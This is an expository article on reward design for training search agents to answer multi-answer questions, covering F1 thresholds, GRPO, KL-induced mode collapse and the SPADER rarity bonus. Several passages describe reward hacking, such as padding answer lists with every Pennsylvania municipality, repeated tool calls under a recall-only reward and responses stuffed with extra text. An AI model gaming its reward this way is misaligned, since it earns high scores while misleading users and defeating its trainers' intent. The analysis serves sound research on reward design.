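# Rewarding Rare Answers in Multi-Answer Question Answering: Diversity Bonuses, Reward Hacking and Redundant Search

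## Questions with many answers and how models are trained on them

The correct response to a multi-answer question is a set of answers. For example, the full answer to "What municipalities are located in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania?" is a list of 75 cities, boroughs and townships. Language models often return the well-known members of such a set and stop. One remedy is to give a larger reward in training for an answer that few other attempts found than for one that nearly every attempt found. Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way in *SPADER*, and the Luzerne question comes from their case studies.

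The 75 names are the question's answer key, the list graders check a response against. A true answer missing from the key counts as wrong. Some of the 75 are head answers, which are easy to find because many pages mention them. For example, Wilkes-Barre, the county seat and largest city, appears in almost any text about the county. Others are long-tail answers, which few pages mention. Black Creek Township is presumably one.

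Graders score a response by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the given answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the response gives. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, if an invented county has eight municipalities and a response gives five names, four of them correct, precision is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 4/8 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.80/1.30, or about 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a response with very few answers scores poorly even if they are all correct. A single correct name has perfect precision but a recall of 0.125, which gives an F1 of only 0.22. Adding one more correct name to the five-name response raises F1 from 0.62 to 0.71, whether that name is the county seat or a hamlet.

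Shi and colleagues also put the Luzerne question to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, without any further training. They used ReAct, a prompting scheme in which a model alternates written reasoning with searches. The model returned seven names, two of which matched the key, for a precision of 0.29, a recall of 0.03 and an F1 of 0.05. The seven included Wilkes-Barre and Pittston, both cities in the county, but the key has "Wilkes-Barre city" rather than "Wilkes-Barre", and the grading required an exact match. The response probably lost credit for several correct answers because of their wording. Even with all seven accepted, though, recall would have been only 0.09.

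### Four datasets

The Luzerne County question comes from *QAMPARI*. Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) generated its questions from Wikidata (a database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia) and from Wikipedia's list tables, then paid crowdworkers to check the answers and reword the questions. Every question has at least five answers, with a mean of 13 and a median of 7. Only 3.5% of the development and test questions have more than 50, so the Luzerne County question is among those with the most answers.

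Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key is incomplete. One of them spent 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions, looking for correct answers missing from the key. This search found at least one for 70% of the questions, and about three per question on average. The missing answers are probably more often obscure than famous. If so, a reward based only on matches with the key will sometimes give no credit for the obscure answers it is meant to encourage.

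*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,357 queries made by combining Wikipedia category names. Each query implies an intersection, union or difference of sets, such as "films set in Rome but not shot there" (an invented example), and has between 2 and 20 answers.

Crowdworkers wrote Mintaka's 20,000 question-answer pairs in English, and translators put them into eight other languages. WebQSP pairs 4,737 questions with formal database queries over Freebase, an older knowledge base. It was built to test the value of training on such queries, not the ability to search text. Shi and colleagues count both datasets among their multi-answer benchmarks. However, Mintaka includes count, superlative and yes/no questions, most of which have one answer, so a gain on Mintaka is weaker evidence about coverage than a gain on QAMPARI.

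### Searching, reading, stopping

In the older way of connecting a model to a search engine, the system retrieves passages once and the model writes its answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a search agent, a model that chooses when to search, what to search for and when it has enough information. In SPADER, the model first writes out some reasoning, then either issues a list of search queries or gives its final answer. Each query returns five short passages. The model reads them and repeats these steps until it gives a final answer.

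Multi-answer questions need such a loop because no single search finds most of the answers. Amouyal and colleagues ran a standard keyword-matching search engine on the QAMPARI test questions and found that the top 10 passages contained 25% of the correct answers and the top 200 contained 61%. An agent that sees five passages per query therefore has to search repeatedly, with a different query each time.

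The agent also has to choose when to stop, and the ReAct run on Luzerne County stopped too early. The model sent three queries in one round, got back text about how many municipalities the county has, and answered with seven names. A SPADER-trained agent searched for two more rounds and returned 42 names.

### Reward, group and advantage

Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves by scoring what it does. The trainer samples rollouts, each of them one complete attempt at a question including any searches, gives each rollout a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable. The model, seen as a probability distribution over rollouts, goes by the name of policy. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the aim as an expected reward:

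J = Σ (probability of the rollout) × (reward of the rollout)

Trainers cannot sum over every possible rollout, so they use a standard identity to estimate the gradient of J as an average over sampled ones. The update pushes up each sampled rollout's log-probability in proportion to its reward. This estimate is noisy. If all rewards are positive, the update raises the log-probability of every sampled rollout, including the poor ones, and favors the good ones only by raising theirs more. Trainers therefore replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the policy does on average and is negative for rollouts that did worse.

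Computing it requires an estimate of the average. One established method, PPO, trains a second network for the purpose. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, does without one. It samples a group of K rollouts for the same question and uses their own mean. As Lin and colleagues give it, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1, …, r_K) / (standard deviation of r_1, …, r_K)

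Suppose K is 4 and the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5, the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5, the mean of their squares is 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the fourth rollout more probable and the other three less probable, even though the middle two found some of the answers. If all four rollouts had earned 0.4, every deviation would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

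A rollout's reward, including any bonus, thus matters only relative to the rewards of the rest of its group. Plain GRPO also assigns the same advantage to the whole rollout, so the search that found Black Creek Township gets the same credit as the useless search after it.

### Why rare answers stay rare

Many training set-ups subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to rollout y, q(y) for the probability under the model in training, R(y) for the reward and κ for the penalty weight. Training then tries to maximise

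Σ q(y)·R(y) − κ · Σ q(y)·ln( q(y) / p(y) )

where the first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence, which is zero when q and p are identical. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what the model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. The solution was already known:

q(y) = p(y) · exp( R(y)/κ ) / Z

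Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the solution, call the right-hand side t(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes κ·ln Z minus κ times the KL divergence of q from t. The first part does not depend on q. The second is smallest, at zero, when q equals t. (*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out this proof for whole rollouts.)

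Now compare two outputs, a and b. Z cancels, and their odds under the best policy are

q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / κ )

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of κ.

Suppose someone asks for one municipality in Luzerne County, and the reference model says Wilkes-Barre 45% of the time, Black Creek Township 0.5% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. The odds between the two correct answers are 90 to 1. Training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and with a small κ, nearly eliminates the wrong answers. Wilkes-Barre rises to 98.9% and Black Creek Township to 1.1%. The rare answer's probability has more than doubled, but the odds are still 90 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a small simulation, where training never made the initially less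 probable of two equally rewarded answers the more probable one.

To be as likely as the common answer, the rare answer needs an extra reward of κ·ln 90, or about 4.5κ. With a κ of 0.1 that is 0.45, nearly half the value of a correct answer. With the κ of 0.001 that Shi and colleagues used, it is only 0.0045. In theory, then, a rarity bonus is easily strong enough, and the difficulty is to keep it from being far too strong. Doubling the bonus from 0.0045 to 0.009 reverses the odds to 90 to 1 in favour of the rare answer, Black Creek Township. GX-Chen and colleagues note that at this κ a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal answers more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

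Actual training falls some way short of this theoretical optimum. Shi and colleagues ran 375 update steps, which are unlikely to reach the exact maximum. A bonus also affects training only when the model samples an answer that earns it. If the model names Black Creek Township in 0.5% of attempts, 92% of groups of 16 rollouts never mention it, and a bonus for that answer has no effect in those groups. The formula also assumes a fixed reward for each output, but a bonus that depends on what the other rollouts found will shrink as the rare answer becomes common.

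For multi-answer questions, y is a whole rollout, including its searches and its final list. Suppose two rollouts each return ten names with six correct, but one finds the six largest towns and the other finds six obscure townships. Under a reward built from F1, they score the same and keep their original odds relative to each other. F1 rewards a longer correct list over a shorter one, which encourages the model to find more answers but not obscure ones in particular.

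Researchers disagree about whether this counts as "mode collapse", in which a model concentrates on one of several good outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output that had some probability in the reference model keeps some. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the same formula that collapse is built in. Both are mathematically correct. An answer with a 1.1% chance is still possible, but coverage is poor in practice because a user who asks once will almost never see it.

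*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts only if carefully tuned. Some GRPO variants now drop the penalty altogether. Without it, a policy that always says Wilkes-Barre earns the same average reward in the one-answer version of the question as a policy that spreads its answers over all 75 names, so the objective does not favour the spread.

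Measurements on tasks other than question answering by search fit this picture, with one qualification. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short programs, either one at a time or three in a single response. Three independent samples from the one-at-a-time model contained 2.09 distinct programs on average, while a single response from the three-at-once model contained 2.98. On a medical task where several diagnoses can be correct together, the diversity score was 0.62 for the model trained to give one diagnosis and 1.00 for the model trained to list several. But prompting the single-diagnosis model to list several, without retraining it, raised its diversity to 0.99. The model could still produce the alternatives, and much of the sameness came from asking for one answer at a time. Training on lists did raise the score for correct diagnoses,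 from 0.67 with that prompt to 0.79.

### What "rare" and "redundant" mean

An answer is rare in the corpus, or long-tail, if few pages mention it. It is rare in the model if the model gives it low probability, as in the 90-to-1 example. It is rare in the group if few of the K rollouts for the question found it. The number of rollouts that found it is its finder count N. A diversity bonus is any reward term that gives a rollout credit for differing from others, and a rarity bonus is a diversity bonus that grows as N falls.

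A low N should often indicate a long-tail answer, as designers of rarity bonuses usually hope, but N also depends on how the rollouts search. If a township appears on only one page, but that page is a list every rollout retrieves, all 16 rollouts find it. If every rollout happens to search for townships, a fair-sized city may have an N of 1. N is noisy too. An answer that each rollout has a 10% chance of finding will have exactly one finder in about a third of groups of 16 and three or more in about a fifth, so its bonus varies considerably between groups.

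Redundancy also takes two forms: across rollouts, when several find the same answers, and within a search, when one rollout keeps searching without finding anything new. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example of the second form, in which a model trained without part of SPADER's reward made 34 search calls on the Luzerne question, went a dozen consecutive rounds without finding a new name, and answered with five names. Either form can occur without the other. Sixteen rollouts might each run one efficient search and all return the same seven towns. A bonus based on finder counts would reflect that overlap but not the wasted searching in the Luzerne example.

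Every such bonus also encourages reward hacking, which is earning high reward without serving the reward's purpose. Suppose a trainer gives one point for each name in the Luzerne answer key and no penalty for wrong names. A model can collect all 75 points by listing all of Pennsylvania's roughly 2,500 municipalities. Recall is perfect, but precision is 3%, and the list is useless to anyone who wanted to know about Luzerne County. Rewarding rarity without checking the answers would be worse, because a made-up township is nearly always unique in its group. The usual defence is a correctness gate, a rule that gives the bonus only to output judged correct or good enough.

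## Rewarding the whole answer set: recall against precision

A trainer who scores a final list must decide how to treat names the model adds when it is unsure. A correct addition raises recall, a wrong one lowers precision, and rewards weigh the two differently. Under some rewards, adding a guess raises the expected reward however unlikely the guess is, while others require its probability to exceed a threshold that simple algebra can give.

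Suppose the answer key has m answers. The model has listed n answers so far, h of them correct, and can add one more candidate, which is in the key with probability p. The running example is a question with 13 correct answers (the QAMPARI mean) and a list of six names, five of them correct.

### Rewards with no price on wrong answers

The simplest reward is any match. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines a strict form, in which a response earns 1 if it is identical to any answer in the key, after minor clean-up of case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. On the Luzerne County question, "Wilkes-Barre city" alone would earn 1. Adding a second name would reduce the reward to 0, because a string with two names is identical to neither, so listing more answers never raises the reward.

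If the grader checks only whether the response contains a correct answer somewhere, the incentive reverses. Adding a candidate raises the chance of success by p times the probability that the list has no correct answer yet, and never lowers it. Even an unlikely candidate is therefore worth adding until the list is certain to contain a correct answer, after which extra text doesn't affect the reward.

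In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (March 2025) made an early comparison of such rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter search agent separately with exact match, containment and F1. Each question had one reference answer, and F1 measured the overlap in words between two short answers rather than the overlap between two lists. The model trained on containment often put the correct answer in a long response full of extraneous information. Average accuracy over three benchmarks, also graded by containment, was 39.7% for the exact-match reward, 59.5% for containment and 60.6% for F1.

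A grader that ignores extra text does not penalize padding, so the near-tie between the last two is unsurprising. Under exact-match grading, the F1-trained model led by 4.6 points on one benchmark and 3.6 on another, and trailed by 0.8 on the third. Gaps this small are weak evidence, because scores can vary as much between random seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), three runs with the same exact-match reward and different seeds reached average accuracies of 26.4%, 30.1% and 31.8%. There is better evidence that the exact-match reward is weaker, since it also did worse in that study.

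Rewarding the number of correct answers, or recall, which is that number divided by m, at least gives credit for more than one answer. The candidate adds p to the expected count and p/m to expected recall. Any candidate with p above zero therefore raises the expected reward, so listing every possible answer maximizes it, as in the Pennsylvania example.

Training does produce this solution, at least where the items are tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model learning to call chemistry tools. The answer key has an average of 3.15 correct calls per question. When rewarded for recall alone, the model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. Recall reached 98%, precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of attempts the model used up its budget of calls without answering. Three rewards that used an F1 term instead of recall each reduced the number of calls to about three,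 and no attempt ran out of budget.

### Half the current F1

F1 puts a price on wrong answers. Precision is h/n and recall is h/m, and with these the formula for F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2h / (n + m)

Adding a candidate raises n by one whatever happens, and raises h by one with probability p. Expected F1 becomes 2(h + p)/(n + m + 1). This exceeds the old value when (h + p)(n + m) > h(n + m + 1), which reduces to

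p > h / (n + m) = F1/2

An extra answer raises expected F1 if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. In the example, F1 is 10/19, or 0.526. A correct seventh name raises it to 12/20 = 0.600, and a wrong one lowers it to 10/20 = 0.500. The possible gain is almost three times the possible loss, so the threshold is 5/19, or 0.263. If the first six names are also uncertain, the rule still holds with h replaced by its expected value.

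Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding result for classifiers, which label each item positive or negative. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the cut-off cannot exceed 0.5. A model that maximises F1 therefore includes every name that is more likely right than wrong.

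The rule is very lenient when F1 is low, so F1 discourages padding mainly in models that already do fairly well. The untrained model's response on Luzerne County had two matches among seven names, against a key of 75. Its threshold was 2/82, so a guess with a 1-in-40 chance of being correct would have been worth adding. Even a useless list of all 2,500 or so Pennsylvania municipalities would have an F1 of about 0.058, higher than the 0.049 this response scored. Lipton and colleagues found more generally that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by labelling everything positive.

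The derivation assumes that m, the length of the full list, is known, but a model has to estimate it from the question. Also, p is the probability that the key contains the answer. For an obscure but true answer, this may be well below the probability that the answer is true, because keys are incomplete.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports training runs with an F1 reward that collapsed because the agent stopped answering. The algebra does not predict this, because the threshold is zero when there are no correct answers yet, so any attempt should score better than no answer. But a missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero, so an agent that was usually wrong had little to gain by trying. Subtracting 0.1 for a skipped search and 0.1 for a missing answer stabilised the training.

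### Leaning towards recall or precision

F-beta generalises F1 with a parameter β that sets the relative weight of recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, F_β is (1 + β²)h / (n + β²m). The same steps as before give a threshold of h/(n + β²m), which equals F_β/(1 + β²). A β above 1 lowers the threshold, and a β below 1 raises it.

| Reward | A further answer pays when p exceeds | In the 13-answer example |
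|---|---|---|
| Any match, strict | never pays | never pays |
| Any match, by containment | 0, until a hit is certain | no effect |
| Number correct, or recall | 0 | 0 |
| F-beta with β = 2 | h/(n + 4m) | 0.086 |
| F1 | h/(n + m) | 0.263 |
| F-beta with β = 0.5 | h/(n + m/4) | 0.541 |
| Precision | h/n | 0.833 |

*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proves that a single probability cut-off is the best possible rule for classifiers, whatever the value of β.

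*KnowCoder-A1* (2025) uses F-beta to score sets of answers drawn from a structured knowledge base. In training, β starts at 0.5, to keep the agent from scoring well with a large, mostly wrong set, and rises to 1 once precision is stable. In the 13-answer example, that switch would lower the threshold for adding a candidate from 0.54 to 0.26, so a candidate with a 40% chance of being correct would be worth adding only in the second phase.

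Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, instead favoured recall. Their model reads a long document, lists the passages it needs and then answers, and part of its reward is an F-beta score on the listed passages. They rejected recall alone because a model could maximise it by selecting every passage. Among the values they tried, β = 2 gave the best accuracy on a benchmark of long documents. With lower values the model missed passages it needed, and with higher ones it selected too many irrelevant ones. That value may not be right for a list of answers, because a wrong municipality in the list reaches the user as a false statement, while an irrelevant passage hinders the model only at an intermediate step.

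The formula also works for free-form text. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines recall over the items of a grading rubric with precision over the separate pieces of a response, so padding the response with irrelevant text lowers the score.

### Extra weight for rare answers

None of these rewards favours rare answers, and an obvious change is to pay more for them. The simplest version adds up points: a correct answer earns w and a wrong one costs c. Listing a candidate then has an expected value of p·w − (1 − p)·c, which is positive when

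p > c / (c + w)

With c fixed at 1, the threshold is 0.50 for w = 1, 0.44 for w = 1.25 and 0.17 for w = 5. Suppose the reward is 1.25 for a correct common answer and 5 for a correct rare one, and the model has ten candidates of each kind, each with a 30% chance of being correct. Listing a common candidate has an expected value of 0.375 − 0.7 = −0.325, so the model does best to leave out all ten. Listing a rare candidate has an expected value of 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, so the model does best to list all ten, even though about seven will be wrong.

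A rarity weight on final answers therefore lowers the standard of evidence for the answers that are hardest to check. This conclusion is derived rather than measured. It describes the policy that would maximise the reward, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

The side effect goes away if the penalty scales with the reward. With w = 5 and c = 4, the threshold is 4/9, or 0.44, the same as for common answers, while a well-supported rare answer still receives four times as much reward as a common one. The trainer then has to decide which wrong answers count as rare, and could use finder counts to do so, since they exist for wrong answers too.

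Another option is to reward rarity earlier in the rollout. In SPADER, Shi and colleagues score the final answer by F1 and give extra reward for rare entities at each search step.

### A²Search: a floor under every list with a hit

*A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the penalty for extra answers matters. It studies ambiguous questions, which a dataset treats as having one answer although several are defensible. One example is where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died. The dataset's answer is Constantinople, but the Çırağan Palace, which stands in that city, is also correct.

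To find such alternatives, Zhang and colleagues ran five search models 16 times each on 49,938 questions. Four other language models then judged whether the retrieved passages supported each new answer, and the researchers kept the answers that at least three accepted. Two of the co-authors checked a sample of 100 of these and agreed with 96. This left 19% of the questions with more than one accepted answer.

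The reward has three levels, with λ as the penalty weight:

- 0 if the response breaks the required format
- 0.1 if the format is right but no answer is correct
- 1 − λ(1 − F1) if at least one answer is correct

F1 here is calculated over whole answers. Two synonyms for the same answer count as one hit among two predictions, so repeating an answer in different words lowers precision. The first correct answer raises the reward from 0.1 to at least 1 − λ.

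Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with three values of λ. At 0.8, the model gave nearly one answer per question throughout training. At 0.2, the number of answers grew rapidly, which raised recall but lowered precision. At 0.4, the number stayed moderate and steady, and they adopted that value.

The list grows at λ = 0.2 because an unnecessary extra answer lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose a question has a single accepted answer, as four-fifths of the training set does, and the model's best candidate has a 50% chance of being correct. If the model adds a second candidate and one of the two is correct, F1 is 2/3 and the reward is 1 − λ/3. Adding the second candidate therefore lowers the reward by λ/3 when the first is correct and raises it by 0.9 − λ/3 when the second is. This raises the expected reward if the second candidate's chance of being correct exceeds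 21% at λ = 0.8, 9% at λ = 0.4 or 4% at λ = 0.2. The penalty also shrinks with each further wrong answer, and the third candidate's is half the second's. At λ = 0.2, a list that contains the correct answer earns at least 0.8, however long it is.

The value 0.4 probably does not carry over to questions with many answers. Once a list is certain to contain a hit, the reward is a linear function of F1, and the threshold is half the current F1 for every λ. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, in which λ cancels out when every rollout in a group has a hit, so the advantages are the same as under plain F1. Most groups would be like that on a question with 13 answers.

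The final 7-billion-parameter model gave 1.51 answers per question on average and a single answer in 75% of cases. The best test of its coverage is AmbigQA, where human annotators supplied about 2.1 answers per question. The model gave fewer, 1.45 on average, and reached a recall of 43.2% and an F1 of 48.1%. A model of the same size, trained on the same questions but with only the original single answers, reached 38.4% and 44.6%. The reward and the extra answers together therefore raised recall by about five points and F1 by 3.5.

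### Multi-Answer RL: a list of fixed length

The trainer can also fix the number of answers instead of leaving it to the model. In Multi-Answer RL (March 2026), Puri and colleagues ask for exactly three answers and give one point for each correct one. If any two are the same after minor clean-up, the whole response scores zero. When a question has only one right answer, the reward effectively measures whether any of the three is correct.

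A reward based only on the number of correct answers, h, would encourage endless guessing. Fixing the length of the answer list prevents this. With n and m both constant, precision, recall and F1 all rise and fall with h, so the model has no trade-off to exploit.

None of the three test tasks involves searching for answers. DDXPlus and MBPP are the medical and programming tasks from the previous section. For HotPotQA-Modified, Puri and colleagues took questions with one correct answer and removed some or all of the passages needed to find it. In the table, "average correct" is the score for correct answers per set of three, and "top-1" is the accuracy of a single answer, either the first in a list or one drawn at random from repeated samples.

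| Task | Measure | Trained on one answer, sampled three times | Same model, prompted for three | Trained on three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | average correct | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| | top-1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | average correct | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| | top-1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| MBPP | average correct | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| | top-1 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

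Training on three answers raised the average-correct score on every task, but on DDXPlus top-1 accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. In the middle column, the single-answer model also fell to 0.42 when the prompt asked it for three diagnoses, which suggests that the training did not cause the drop. The reward does not correct the drop because it ignores order, so a list gets the same reward whether its best diagnosis is first or third. On MBPP, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

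The scale of the average-correct score is unclear. Puri and colleagues define it as the share of a set's answers that are correct, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the MBPP figures, which reach 1.35, must be counts. On DDXPlus, a share of 0.79 with a first answer that is right 42% of the time would require the other two answers to be right about 97% of the time. Perhaps the top-1 column uses a stricter standard of correctness. The comparisons within a row hold either way, but the 0.79 may not mean that 79% of the diagnoses were correct.

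They also compared the two models on DDXPlus using equal numbers of answers, with 30 separate responses from the single-answer model and ten lists of three from the other model. The lists contained about eight different diagnoses per patient on average, and the separate responses contained about four. Asking the single-answer model more often does not make up for the difference, because it keeps repeating the same few diagnoses.

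Someone other than the model now has to choose how many answers it gives. Three names can cover at most 23% of a 13-answer key and 4% of the Luzerne County key, and on a question with two answers, at least one of the three must be wrong. Puri and colleagues also trained models to give two, three, four and five diagnoses, and the score fell from 0.78 at two to 0.62 at five. If these scores are the share of listed diagnoses that are correct, as defined, the number of correct diagnoses per list about doubled, from 1.6 to 3.1. Five diagnoses would then still be too few for one DDXPlus patient in the paper, who has nine accepted diagnoses. The list's F1 would be about 0.44, and a sixth diagnosis would be worth adding if it had more than a 22% chance of being correct.

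A fixed length also lets the model choose which correct answers to give and, like F1, doesn't favor rare ones. The ban on repeats doesn't favor them either, and it applies only to wording. Puri and colleagues print three programs to show their variety, but two of them convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing in little more than their intermediate variables.

A calibrated variant of the method provides the estimate of p for each answer that the threshold rules need. The model outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the mean squared error of these confidences. If the confidences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and only the first answer is right, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, so their mean is 0.18 and the reward is 0.82. On all three tasks, the variant produced about as many correct answers as the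 plain method.

On DDXPlus, the stated confidence in the first answer was within 0.01 of its actual accuracy on average, compared with 0.16 for the plain version. With calibration that close, a user could ask for a long list and cut it at any threshold they chose. On HotPotQA-Modified the gap was still 0.31, and a calibrated model trained on single answers did better, at 0.13. Puri and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to one, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the correct answer. Three answers at 0.33 each would all pass the 0.263 threshold from the 13-answer example, even though their actual chances of being correct were closer to 0.09.

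## A reward for rare entities at each search step: SPADER

A reward on the final list affects which names the model reports, but the model can usually report only names its searches have found. If no search retrieves a passage about Black Creek Township, the model can list it only by recalling or guessing the name. SPADER also rewards the model when a search retrieves a correct name, and the reward is larger if few other rollouts retrieved the same name.

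### What a search earns

The trainer works out the search rewards after all the rollouts for a question have finished. It takes the passages that each round of searching returned and looks in them for names from the answer key. Before comparing, it converts everything to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and standardises spacing and special characters. A name counts as found if its exact wording then appears in the passages, and it counts only once per rollout. The trainer also needs the name's finder count N. Each new find earns

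α + β/N

The first term is the same for every correct name, and the second is the rarity bonus. Shi and colleagues set α to 1, β to 4 and K to 16. A name that only one rollout finds therefore earns 5, a name that two find earns 3, and a name that all 16 find earns 1.25. The reward for one round of searching is

( sum of α + β/N over the new names − search cost ) / m

where m is the number of answers in the key. The cost is 0.01 per search call, and a round with three queries counts as three calls. When the model gives its final list, it earns the F1 of that list, or −1 if the format is invalid.

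The reward counts only names in the answer key, so it has a built-in correctness gate. Rarity doesn't affect the reward for the final list, so SPADER also avoids the lower standard of evidence that a rarity weight on final answers would create.

Suppose a question has 13 answers, and a rollout searches twice, with three queries each time. The first round retrieves five correct names. All 16 rollouts find four of them, which earn 1.25 each, and four rollouts find the fifth, which earns 2. The total is 7, and subtracting 0.03 for the queries and dividing by 13 gives a reward of 0.54. The second round retrieves two new correct names. One earns 5 because no other rollout finds it, and the other earns 3 because only one other rollout does. The total is 8, which gives a reward of 0.61, more than the first round earned with five names. The model then lists seven names, six of them correct, for an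 F1 of 12/20 = 0.60.

Retrieving a name earns a rollout more reward than reporting it. If this rollout had retrieved one more name that no other rollout found, it would have earned another 5/13, or 0.38. Adding that name to the final list would have raised F1 from 0.60 to 14/21 = 0.67, a gain of 0.07. Before costs and discounting, a rollout that alone found all 13 answers would earn a total search reward of 5. If all 16 rollouts found all 13, each would earn 1.25 for searching, while the reward for the final list is at most 1.

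The search penalty is tiny by comparison. As written, the equation divides the penalty by m along with everything else, so the reward for one name that every rollout finds offsets the penalty for 125 search calls (1.25/0.01), whatever the length of the answer key. If the penalty were outside the brackets, the same name would offset about ten calls on a 13-answer question and fewer than two on the Luzerne County question.

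### Comparing rollouts step by step

Plain GRPO gives a whole rollout one advantage. SPADER instead calculates one for each step, where a step is either a round of searching or the final answer. Shi and colleagues call this Step-wise Peer Advantage. It starts from the return, which is the reward at a step plus the later rewards in that rollout, with a discount of 10% per step:

G_t = r_t + 0.9·r_(t+1) + 0.81·r_(t+2) + …

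In the example, the return is 0.60 for the final answer, 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 1.15 for the second search, and 0.54 + 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.57 for the first. The discount discourages delay much more than the search penalty does. Postponing an answer with an F1 of 0.60 by one round lowers the return by 0.06, while three more queries lower it by about 0.002.

The trainer then applies GRPO's formula to the returns of all rollouts at the same step number. A rollout that has already answered counts as zero in the mean but gets no update for steps it never took.

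Suppose a group has four rollouts at step 2. One is still searching and has a return of 1.15, two give their answers and earn F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.35, and the last answered at step 1 and counts as zero. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so the search gets an advantage of +1.56 and the two answers get 0 and −0.36. The answer with an F1 of 0.50 gets no positive advantage because another rollout is still collecting search rewards. This discourages the early stopping that Shi and colleagues set out to correct.

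The zeros also have a drawback late in a group. Suppose 15 of the 16 rollouts have answered and the last is still searching. If its return is positive, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether the return is 0.9 or 0.02. Answering immediately and running one more useless search are then reinforced equally, despite the search cost and the discount, as long as the search is followed by an answer with at least one correct name. This follows from the published equations, assuming that the standard deviation includes the zeros as the mean does. How often it matters depends on how many rollouts are still searching after the rest of their group has answered.

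Comparing rollouts by step number has a broader problem. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, point out that an advantage should measure how much better an action is than the alternatives available in the same situation. At step 1 the comparison is fair because every rollout has seen only the question. From step 2 on, the rollouts have usually made different searches and read different passages. Suppose one rollout starts step 3 with 12 of 13 answers and retrieves the last one, which no other rollout finds. It earns 0.38 for the search and then an F1 of 0.90, for a return of 1.19. A slower rollout starts step 3 with two names, retrieves six that every rollout finds at some point, and lists all eight. Its return is 1.26, so its routine search scores higher than the search that found the hardest name.

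Yao and colleagues call this error systematic and argue that it grows as rollouts become more diverse, which is what a rarity bonus is meant to encourage. The error may affect training less than this suggests. If each rollout's reward depends only on that rollout, a baseline that doesn't depend on the action being evaluated leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and mainly adds noise. But a reward containing 1/N depends on the whole group, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean then changes what training maximises.

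Scoring whole rollouts may be worse. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared step-level and whole-rollout estimates with a stricter reference, in which the actions share both a current state and a history. Step-level estimates were biased, but whole-rollout estimates were considerably more so. However, the steps in those step-level groups shared a current state, while SPADER requires only the same step number. Shi and colleagues chose the looser rule because search results vary too much for states to match exactly. They describe their baseline as a comparison between rollouts that have used the same number of turns, and do not claim that the rollouts are in equivalent situations.

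### Training and main results

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 12,000 questions (6,000 from QAMPARI and 2,000 each from Mintaka, WebQSP and QUEST). Each model went through the questions once, with 16 rollouts per question. The search tool used a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. For each query, a keyword search retrieved 50 passages, and a re-ranking model kept the best five.

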